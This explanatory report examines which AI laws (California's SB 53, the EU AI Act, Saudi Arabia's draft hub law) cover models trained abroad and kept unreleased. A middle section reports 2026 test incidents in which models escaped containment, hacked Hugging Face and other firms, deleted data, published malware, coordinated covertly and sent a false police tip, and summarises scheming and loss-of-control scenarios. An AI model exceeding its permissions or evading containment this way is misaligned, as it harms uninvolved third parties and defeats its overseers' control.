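# Which laws apply to AI models trained abroad and never released

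## What has to happen before an AI law applies?

A company's duties under an artificial intelligence (AI) law begin with a trigger, which is an event or fact specified in the law. The trigger might be selling access to a model or training one with more than a set amount of computation; merely having a powerful model is not enough. Many AI laws have a trigger tied to the market, but a company can train a model in a foreign data centre and use it internally or store it, without ever offering it to customers. Which laws then apply, if any, depends on the trigger each legislature chose and on how closely the company or the model is connected to that legislature's territory.

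### From a training run to a trained model

The AI models at issue here are long lists of numbers called weights. California's *SB 53* (2025), a statute on the most powerful models, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A training run is the process of adjusting those numbers. Thousands of chips process a huge amount of text and other data. The model predicts what comes next, and after each batch the software adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions slightly better.

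Developers call this long phase pretraining. They then shape the model's behavior in post-training, using worked examples, human ratings and automatically scored tasks. When legislators first proposed thresholds based on computation, the standard view was that pretraining used about 99 percent of training computation. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025).

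The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Third Way, a US think tank, compares this to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,800 years to finish a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and 20,000 such chips would need about ten weeks. People disagree about which operations to count, but a developer has to know the rough size of a run in advance because it has to find enough chips.

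Training produces a file of weights, which the developer can copy or send to another country without shipping anything physical. Broadly, three things can happen to this file.

The developer can release the model, which means letting people outside the company use it through an app, a paid API for other firms' software, or downloadable weights.

A developer can also keep a model for its own use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment and define it as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. (A system here is the model plus what surrounds it, such as its instructions and the databases it can search.) A common example is writing software. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company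 Anthropic, that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code.

The developer can also store the weights without running the model. It might do this because the model was disappointing, because a better one arrived, or because the company is waiting.

An unreleased model is any trained model that nobody outside the developer can use, whether the developer uses it internally or keeps it in storage. The three outcomes are not permanent. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and think some may only ever be used there.

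In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. A company that gives its newest model to all its engineers has therefore not deployed it under the statute, although researchers would call this internal deployment. The statute also defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the drafters evidently saw these as different activities.

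### Three kinds of trigger

Under a market-entry trigger, a law starts to apply when someone first supplies a model or system to a market or to the public. The EU AI Act has such a trigger for general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 2 of the Act, as amended in July 2026, the rules cover providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever they are based. A US developer that sells French firms access to such a model meets this trigger on the day it first makes the model available to them.

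A compute trigger depends on how much computation is used to train a model. In the standard example, SB 53, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including computation the person "intends to use". A company can therefore become a frontier developer at the start of a training run, months before the model is finished. A compute threshold in a statute need not be a trigger, though. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP mainly separates general-purpose models with ordinary duties from those with heavier ones.

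A developer trigger depends on facts about the company, such as its revenue, its research spending or the models it trained before. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this approach and suggest basing the trigger on a certain amount of yearly spending on AI research and development. A company that spent more would owe duties across its business, even if none of its models crossed a separate threshold. They take the idea from American regulation of banks and insurers, where risky products change quickly and the firms selling them are easier to identify than the products. In 2025 they counted only five to ten US firms working at the frontier.

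Legislatures can combine these triggers in one statute. SB 53 has a revenue test as well as a compute test. A frontier developer whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year becomes a "large frontier developer", with further duties. The statute also requires a developer to publish a transparency report about a new model, but only when the developer deploys that model. Because each duty has its own trigger, a statute can apply to an unreleased model for some purposes and not others.

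A trigger determines only when a duty begins. For a state's law to apply to this company at all, there must also be a nexus, a link to the state's territory, people or market. Market-entry triggers establish a nexus because supplying a market is a link to it. Compute triggers do not, because a run of 10^26 operations meets them whether it takes place in Texas or Riyadh. A legislature that wants its duties to cover a run in Riyadh has to base the nexus on something else, usually the developer.

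### Why product law begins at the market

The EU AI Act's focus on placing products on the market comes from older EU product law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the Act as a module of the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common architecture for product safety, which supports more than 70 regulations and directives on goods such as toys, medical devices, radio equipment and pressure vessels. The European Commission's *'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the standard handbook to this body of law, calls placing on the market the "most decisive point in time" for the application of the rules.

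A firm that makes tanks for compressed gas, for example, has to do several things before it first supplies a tank: design it to the legal safety requirements, assess the risks, complete the conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and compile a technical file. The tank enters the market when the firm first supplies it, and the European Commission explains that this date determines which requirements each individual item has to meet.

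This starting point is convenient for inspectors because sales leave records. The Blue Guide's test is an offer or agreement between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in a finished product, and such dealings produce contracts, advertisements and invoices. Imported goods also pass through customs, where officials can hold a suspicious consignment. Public AI services leave similar traces. Kwon and Casper list user reports, analysis by outside researchers, press coverage and attention from competitors, and point out that a system used only within a company generates none of these.

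Market entry is also the point at which authorities have a finished product to inspect. The Commission's test requires manufacture to be complete, so they examine the tank that customers will use rather than a prototype that engineers may still change.

The EU AI Act does not apply to product-oriented research, testing and development until a model or system enters the market or is put into service. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases this exclusion on supporting innovation and respecting the freedom of science. Article 2 makes the exclusion binding, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) interprets the exclusion to mean that experimentation and planning before a model or system is marketed or put into service do not by themselves make the Act apply. The exclusion is practical because most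 prototypes never become products, so a duty to document every one would be expensive and protect few people.

The AI Act's focus on market entry also has a reason that has little to do with safety. Like other EU product rules, the Act exists partly so that goods can circulate among the member states under a single set of requirements. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, puts the functioning of the internal market first among its aims. A product that never enters the market does not affect how the market functions. For the same reason, EU product law does not stop a European factory from making goods below EU standards for sale outside the EU, as the Commission notes in the Blue Guide.

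According to the Commission's guide, a product is not placed on the market when the manufacturer makes it for its own use (unless the particular law covers own use), still has it in stock, or transfers it as a pre-production unit for testing. These cases resemble internal deployment, storage and pre-release evaluation of AI models, but the parallel is only suggestive, since the guide is older than the AI Act and concerns mostly physical goods.

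Own use has the most exceptions. For lifts, machinery, measuring instruments and several other goods, duties can also begin at "putting into service", which is the first use of the product in the EU for its intended purpose. Employees' first use of a machine their employer provides counts as putting it into service. The AI Act has a version of this concept for AI systems, and the Act's definitions determine how far it covers internal deployment.

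### What the market-entry approach assumes

Applying a law from the point a product reaches the market works well only if development ends before use begins and the harms that matter come from users outside the company. Kwon and Casper describe both conditions as assumptions that AI regulation inherited from product law. They hold up well for pressure vessels, which aren't filled with compressed gas while they are being designed or stored in a warehouse.

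The stages of AI development overlap. Engineers can use a model to write production code while colleagues are still fine-tuning it, and a model that helps design its successor is both in use and part of research. Kwon and Casper add that a model may move gradually from experiment to daily reliance, with no moment that anyone would call deployment. Customers of public products want a stable version, which forces the developer to periodically declare one finished. Developers of internal systems don't face that pressure, so an inspector may never have a finished version to inspect.

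The assumption about outside users has more merit, because keeping a model away from them prevents them from misusing it, which is a large class of danger. But this does not by itself prevent theft of the weights or stop a model from acting against the wishes of the people running it. People disagree about how seriously to take those two dangers, and much of the case for regulating unreleased models depends on the answer.

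Using market entry as the trigger for a law is a choice, and legislatures have chosen differently for other hazards. Kwon and Casper point to medicines, where US companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules on dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, and found that limits on access and use inside the organisation were a recurring theme. These comparisons are limited, because a trained model is a file and is harder to locate than a reactor.

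### One training run, four cases

The following fictional example holds the technology fixed and varies only the legal links. Suppose a developer completes a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifth more than the Californian threshold, in a data zone in Saudi Arabia. A data zone is a data centre or area in one state where some or all foreign law applies in place of local law; a Saudi draft law would provide for them. The developer never lets anyone else use the model.

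| Case | Developer | What happens after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | A California company | Its staff in San Francisco use the model |
| B | The same California company | It runs the model only in the zone and sends research results to its staff in the EU |
| C | A developer with no office, staff or customers in the EU or the US | It uses the model internally |
| D | The California company again | It stores the model and never uses it |

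In Case A the model was trained abroad, but people in San Francisco send it requests and act on its answers. In Case B nobody in the EU uses the model. Something it helped produce enters the EU, perhaps a chip design or a better method for training the next model, and the European staff may only ever see it as a report.

Case C lacks the links that European and American legislators usually rely on. The developer has no premises to inspect and no sales to restrict, although the effects of its activities could still cross borders. In Case D, the Californian company remains but the model is not being used, so the only link is that the company once carried out the training run. Case D is also the least stable of the four, because the weights still exist and it becomes Case A as soon as someone in San Francisco loads them.

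## What can go wrong with a model that is never released?

A model that is never released can still harm people outside the company that built it, because developers rarely seal a model off. They connect it to servers, code and sometimes the internet so that it can do useful work, and their staff act on what it finds. The market-entry approach relies partly on the idea that a model outsiders can't use won't harm them, which is true of misuse by outsiders but not of these other risks.

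Until mid-2026, the argument about unreleased models was mostly about hypothetical scenarios. Between July and September that year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

### Two scenarios from 2025

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues focused on two dangers of internal deployment, loss of control and the unchecked accumulation of power. They thought these were especially likely to harm society if nobody governed internal deployment, and they deliberately left out many other dangers, including misuse.

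Their loss-of-control scenario begins when a developer puts a model to work on AI research. The model writes training code, prepares data for its successor and perhaps takes over some of the safety research. But it is "scheming", the field's term for covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Its work looks good, so the developer gives it more computing power and wider permissions, which it uses for its own ends. By the time anyone notices, people may no longer be able to correct it.

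For this to happen, the model has to do much of the research with little supervision, have goals of its own, hide them during testing and get past the company's monitoring. The research ability is now the easiest part to accept, since Dario Amodei has put the share of Anthropic's code written by AI at about 90 percent, although writing code is a smaller job than directing research. Whether a model would have goals of its own and hide them is much more contested.

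The power scenario can happen even if the model does exactly what its developer wants. A company's AI speeds up its AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. Stix and colleagues call a runaway version of this an internal "intelligence explosion". The company pulls far ahead of everyone else, and outsiders don't see it happening because the company sells none of the new models. Its leaders gain unchecked power, which could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or suddenly.

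This assumes that faster research keeps producing gains and does not run short of chips or ideas. It also assumes that the company keeps its best models to itself. Stix and colleagues think competition pushes companies to do so, because the first to automate AI researchers can use them to get further ahead. But a company that needs revenue to pay for chips has a strong reason to keep selling its best models.

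Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies test for scheming before internal use, limit who can use the newest models, set up an oversight board, share information with government agencies and plan with governments for emergencies. Anthropic took a small step of this kind in November 2026, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

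### What internal models have discovered

Both scenarios require models that can do original research, and by 2026 internal models were doing it. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that as points are added to a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's disproof.

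The kind of ability that produces a harmless disproof in geometry might do harm when applied to cryptography. Large quantum computers would break much of the encryption in use today, so governments are moving to replacements, many of them based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers presenting results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth describes a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers want.

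A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for digital signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new systems. On December 3, the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

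The standards survived, and most of the results were good news for the people who rely on them. But only Anthropic knew of the discovery at first, and it decided when to publish. If the attack had broken the standards, Anthropic's staff would have known before anyone whose data depended on them. This is close to Case B, in which only the research results leave the place where the model runs. Publishing a paper gives no one access to the model, so it would not by itself meet a market-entry trigger.

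### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most powerful public model, and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to the unreleased model, which the company calls Internal Model 1. It was one of several research models that OpenAI began training in May and June and did not intend to release.

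During training, OpenAI had meant to keep many of the model's agents (copies working on separate tasks) apart from each other and off the internet. But on May 12 an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server, and on May 26 an agent reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after repairs.

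Over the following days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and collected credentials from machines in four regions, including credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. An agent also entered a customer's application running on Modal, another cloud company. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own models.

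No human directed any of this. The agents were looking for answers to test tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

OpenAI judged that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks and called the incident a "warning shot". It isolated Internal Model 1's weights and delayed some of its training runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model, from the same family as the upcoming Astra, created an administrator credential for itself in a separate test.

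Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the US and the EU, and found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include internal use. But a duty that began with internal deployment would have come too late on May 26, when agents were getting onto the internet from training runs before OpenAI had a finished model to deploy even internally.

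The breach is also relevant to Case C, the developer with no office, staff or customers in the EU or the US. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this test and had not agreed to take part. A model running in a Saudi data zone could break into a server in Paris or Chicago in the same way, even if its developer had never done business there.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September, bringing the total to four incidents across seven runs. The models were supposed to break into fictional companies in a closed simulation. They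 were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | Status at the time | Effect outside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version, in January 2026 | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In pre-release testing | Attacked a real company in four runs, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | In pre-release testing | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database |
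| Internal research model | Not intended for general release | Broke into unrelated companies' systems, then stopped |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described the tests as pre-deployment, and the models' release status is partly inferred from that. So three of the four models belonged to product lines that customers would eventually use. Only the internal research model fits the description of a model that is never released.

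In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends), because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind. Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers showed each piece separately to other copies of the model, the copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

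The company also revised its account of its most encouraging example, in which the internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, which suggests that the other company was lucky the model stopped the first time.

The incidents are evidence of a simpler danger than the scheming that Stix and colleagues describe. A capable model can pursue an ordinary task too far, with nobody watching closely enough to stop it. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

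These incidents also weaken the assumption that a model is safer before release, because the same model can be more dangerous inside the company, with weaker safeguards or none, than when customers use it. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that come with its public models because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI's models were also running with weaker safeguards than its public products.

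The victims were not a reliable source of warnings. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The January incident came to light only in August, which raises the question of how a regulator could learn about such models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar experience when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The internet access was deliberate in this case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nine in 43 is a high rate, but the tests asked the model to hack something, so we can't infer much from it about how often a model doing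 office work would cause harm.

In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during tests (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Four developers have now been affected in one year, so the cause is unlikely to be one company's carelessness.

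### Smaller harms from internal use

Hacking tests make up a minority of internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes what Claude did in more routine conditions. The model ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data behind an access restriction or fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behavior much less serious than the break-ins.

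In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a police website in Philadelphia, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Police said that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). They didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, and *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they criticized the delay. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

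Haiku 4.5 had already been released by the time of the false tip. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, dates from October 2025, nine months before the tip. Any market-entry trigger based on selling the model in the US had therefore already been met. But the tip came from Anthropic's own testing and involved no customers. A law whose duties cover only customers' use of a model can miss harm from internal use, even when the model is on sale.

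### The case for leaving unreleased models alone

People who would rather regulate models when they reach the market have good arguments. Most recorded harm from AI comes from released models, which have vastly more users, including some who intend harm, so a regulator with a small staff might reasonably start with them. The record for internal models is less complete, since it depends on developers searching their own logs and publishing what they find. But when Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, it found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Serious cases therefore seem to be rare, at least at that company.

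The users of an internal model are also employees, so the company can check who they are, limit what they do and dismiss them. It can do none of this with an anonymous customer. This is a strong reason to worry less about misuse, but it is less reassuring about the 2026 break-ins, because no employee asked the models to attack Hugging Face or the other organisations. There, it mattered whether staff noticed in time, and at OpenAI nearly ten weeks passed between the first note on the server and the security alert that exposed the full problem.

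Better computer security may be all that is needed. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes this view of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. He considers the Hugging Face breach mostly a failure of containment and thinks the security practices of the past three decades still determine how such cases turn out. Sophos sells security products and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents.

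The argument is harder to apply to OpenAI, which had restricted its models' access to the internet. The models got around the restrictions twice. Better controls might have stopped them, but relying on better controls means assuming that a developer can always build ones its most capable model can't get around, and a developer testing a new model does not yet know how capable it is.

Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Nothing that happened in 2026 contradicts this. The effects were stolen credentials, exposed and deleted data, malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and one false police tip. These harmed people who had no say in the tests, but the harm was far smaller than in either scenario in Stix and colleagues' paper. The incidents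 are not evidence for the power scenario in particular, because it concerns what a company's leaders do with a model that works.

The OpenAI case comes closest to loss of control. Some agents set aside their own tasks to gain access and gather information for the group, and they kept communicating after OpenAI wiped their message board. But they were still trying to pass a test, and OpenAI stopped them.

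Legislators have taken the objection that early duties burden research more seriously than any other, and it is why the EU AI Act excludes product-oriented research and testing. The objection also applies to the 2026 break-ins, because they happened during tests of whether a model is dangerous. If a law made such tests slow or expensive, companies might run fewer of them, and customers might be the first to discover that a model can hack.

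The burden of regulating unreleased models depends on the duty imposed. Requiring a developer to get permission before every experiment would be a heavy burden, much heavier than requiring it to secure its test environments and report break-ins. The 2026 incidents most directly support the latter two duties. Partly to avoid holding back other research, Stix and colleagues also limit their proposals to the most advanced systems with broad capabilities, which few companies build.

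The case for leaving a model unregulated is strongest when it is in storage, as in Case D. Stored weights cannot send messages or break into anything. The remaining dangers are that someone steals them or that the developer starts using the model again. OpenAI put Internal Model 1 in roughly this position by isolating its weights, but only after the model had broken into another company.

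## Whose law governs a training run in a foreign data zone?

A state's law normally applies to everything that happens on its territory, so a company that trains a model in another country has to follow that country's rules. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would create an exception by allowing data centres on Saudi soil to operate under foreign law. The training run in Cases A to D takes place in one of these data centres. The company could have fewer legal duties there than in an ordinary Saudi data centre, because some Saudi law would not apply and the foreign law might require nothing until the model reaches a market.

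### From state archives to AI computing

The idea comes from Estonia, which keeps important public records in digital form and could lose them in an attack. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to store copies of key databases, including its land register, in a data centre there. Luxembourg gave the premises protections similar to an embassy's, and people began to call the arrangement a data embassy. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the Saudi proposal to the Estonian arrangement.

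A data embassy works well for archives. Estonian law governs a land register entry from the moment an official makes it, so rules for the copy in Luxembourg already exist.

The Saudi regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), wants to attract companies as well as governments. CST (2025) presented two of its three types of hub as a way for "major AI and Cloud Computing companies" to serve customers worldwide. The idea has since spread beyond Saudi Arabia. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (May 2026) proposed a common framework for "digital embassies", which would cover a country's AI computing as well as its stored data.

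### Private, extended and virtual hubs

The draft defines a hub as a data centre in Saudi Arabia or a physically isolated, clearly marked part of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The type of hub determines who runs it and which foreign law applies.

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
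| Who runs it | A foreign government | A private operator | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Whose data it hosts | The government's own | The operator's own, or its subscribers' | The provider's customers' |
| Governing law | The guest country's | The guest country's | That of an approved state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
| What it needs first | A bilateral agreement | A bilateral agreement and an approved operator | Saudi approval of the provider and the foreign state |

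A guest country is a state that has signed a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia to set up a private or extended hub.

Lawyers disagree about whom extended hubs serve. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, describes them as hosting data for the guest country, with an approved operator managing the site. Clyde & Co and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) describe them as serving private parties, which is closer to CST's stated aim of attracting companies.

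If Clyde & Co are right, an extended hub would suit the California company in Cases A, B and D, because the company could be the operator and train its own model there. But the US government would first have to sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia and guarantee that the company would comply with the relevant laws, as Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* explains.

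A virtual hub would need no such agreement. The company would rent computing power from a Saudi provider and choose US law. The hub might then import only federal law or some state law too. It isn't obvious which state's law that would be, since many AI companies have their headquarters in California but are incorporated in Delaware. California's SB 53 could apply to the company whatever law the hub imports, depending on the scope of the statute.

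The virtual hub also gives a company some choice over which law applies. A developer could set up a subsidiary in a country with no AI law and make the subsidiary the customer, but Saudi Arabia would first have to approve that country.

### What the draft covers without mentioning training

Law firms' summaries of the draft law mention no rules for building, training or testing AI models. CMS reports that "AI" appears only in the title, and that the text refers instead to "advanced technologies" used in data centres. One of the law's stated aims is to encourage foreign governments and companies to develop these technologies for peaceful purposes.

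The hosting rules are broad enough to cover a training run. In a virtual hub, foreign law would govern "customer content", which Pinsent Masons says includes software, text, images and other data that a customer stores, transmits or processes. Training code is software, the training text and finished weights are data, and a training run processes all of them.

It is less clear whether foreign law would also replace Saudi rules about the developer's conduct. Suppose Saudi Arabia required companies to test a model's hacking ability before using it. This would be a duty on the company and arguably not a rule about content, so on a narrow reading it would still apply to a customer in a virtual hub. The problem is smaller in an extended hub, where the guest country's law would govern the operator's services.

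Saudi Arabia would also keep some powers. The operator of an extended hub would remain subject to Saudi law for what it did outside the hub, unless it had a specific exemption, according to Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). In a virtual hub, Saudi authorities could act if they reasonably thought that hosting or processing the content might harm Saudi Arabia or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs. The Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty. Customers in a virtual hub would then have at least 120 days to move their data.

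These powers would let the government respond to danger but would not require a developer to look for it beforehand. It's also doubtful that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would qualify as harm to another state, since the victim was a company.

### The draft's status and Saudi rules on training

As far as public reports show, the draft had not become law by late 2026. CST took comments on it from April 14 to May 14, 2025. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* says that the government has not enacted the draft. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, published in July 2026, does not include it in a list of new Saudi AI policies. If enacted, the law would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, according to Reed Smith.

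Saudi Arabia is adding computing capacity anyway. Computer Weekly reported that in May 2025 Nvidia announced a deal to ship 18,000 advanced AI chips to the country's state-owned Public Investment Fund, the first of several hundred thousand planned over five years. That shipment alone might be enough for the training run in Cases A to D. By September 2026 the government was planning more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

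Amazon's cloud business planned to open its first Saudi region in December 2026 and to provide up to 50 megawatts in the country's first "AI Zone" by 2028 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December*, 2026). The AI Zone is a computing site, and it would become a data zone under foreign law only if Saudi Arabia enacted the Hub Law or something similar.

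Saudi Arabia has no AI-specific law, so other laws govern training there. The most relevant is the Personal Data Protection Law, which covers any processing of personal data in the Kingdom, as Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia* explains. Web text contains names and personal details, so a developer training on it in Riyadh would have to comply whether or not it planned to release the model. Cybersecurity controls and data centre rules may also apply, but none of these rules requires a developer to find out whether its model is dangerous.

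Saudi Arabia's National AI Risk Management Framework of 2026 gives developers guidance on managing risks when they design, train and test models. It covers private organisations in the country but is not binding. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* describes a five-stage process that starts with defining the system and its uses.

The Responsible AI Policy could matter more. The Saudi Data and AI Authority's draft, published in April 2026, covers anyone who develops, uses or publishes AI applications or solutions in Saudi Arabia, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026). It sorts systems into four risk levels, with registration for certain applications and audits for high-risk systems, as Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance*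 (2026) reports.

This policy would apply to developing an application in Saudi Arabia, whether or not the application enters the market. It might therefore cover a model that is never released, although a trained model with nothing built around it may not count as an application or solution. DGA Group lists the policy as already issued, but Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Responsible AI Policy* (2026) still showed the consultation as being processed in August. Even a final version would be a policy, not a statute, and its legal force would depend on how the government chose to enforce it.

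### Imported and displaced law

A data zone can import only the duties that the foreign law contains. Suppose Germany signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia, and a developer trained a general-purpose model in an extended hub in Riyadh under German law, which includes directly applicable EU law. If the developer kept the model to itself and never placed it on the market, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not begin, just as they would not if the developer had trained the model in Munich.

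Nils Rauer, an AI lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Frankfurt, welcomed the Saudi draft partly because it could let the AI Act apply in a hub without a complex procedure. He may be right, but the Act could apply there without yet imposing any duties.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, regulates the processing of personal data even when there is no product or sale. If the hub imported the GDPR along with the AI Act, the developer would have duties as soon as the training run used someone's personal data. Foreign law in a zone can therefore regulate an unreleased model if the law's duties don't depend on release.

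Some foreign duties would apply to the developer even in an ordinary Saudi data centre, because the foreign legislature regulates its companies' activities abroad. A zone adds only duties that would otherwise be limited to the foreign state's territory. For example, a country might require safety tests for every large training run on its own territory, and an agreement with Saudi Arabia could extend that requirement to a hub.

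The zone's overall effect on an unreleased model depends on which rules it brings in and which it displaces. A foreign law that applies only when a model enters the market adds no rules for an unreleased one. The zone also displaces few rules at present, because Saudi Arabia has so little binding law on training. A hub under German law would replace Saudi data protection rules with European ones. If the guest country had no general data protection law, the hub might displace the Saudi rules without replacing them.

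Foreign law could displace more Saudi law in these zones in future. DGA Group expects Saudi Arabia to eventually follow its non-binding AI policies with binding rules. If those rules applied to development, a company training a model in an ordinary data centre in Riyadh might have to assess the model's risks before release, while a company in an extended hub next door might not.

The draft does set some rules for hubs. An extended hub's operator would have to follow international best practices in data protection, cybersecurity and data centre services, and a strict regulator might argue that good cybersecurity includes keeping a model contained during hacking tests. But data centre security mainly means keeping intruders out, whereas the models in the 2026 incidents broke into other people's systems from inside. Without more specific wording, an operator could reasonably say that it had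 protected its servers as required.

### Does foreign law turn a hub into foreign territory?

This argument might not hold if a German-law hub counted as German territory. A developer using an AI system there would then be using it "in the Union", and the AI Act's rules on putting systems into service might apply to the developer's own use.

Ghosh, Wade and Brown give this view some support in *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*, where they write that data embassies, like traditional embassies, would be considered part of the originating country's territory.

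The comparison with embassies suggests that the host state's law still applies in a foreign data zone. An embassy has special protections, but it remains the host state's territory, and its diplomats have a duty to respect the host's laws. In *Radwan v Radwan*, a man had divorced his wife at the Egyptian consulate in London, and the English High Court held that the divorce had not taken place in Egypt because the consulate was not Egyptian territory.

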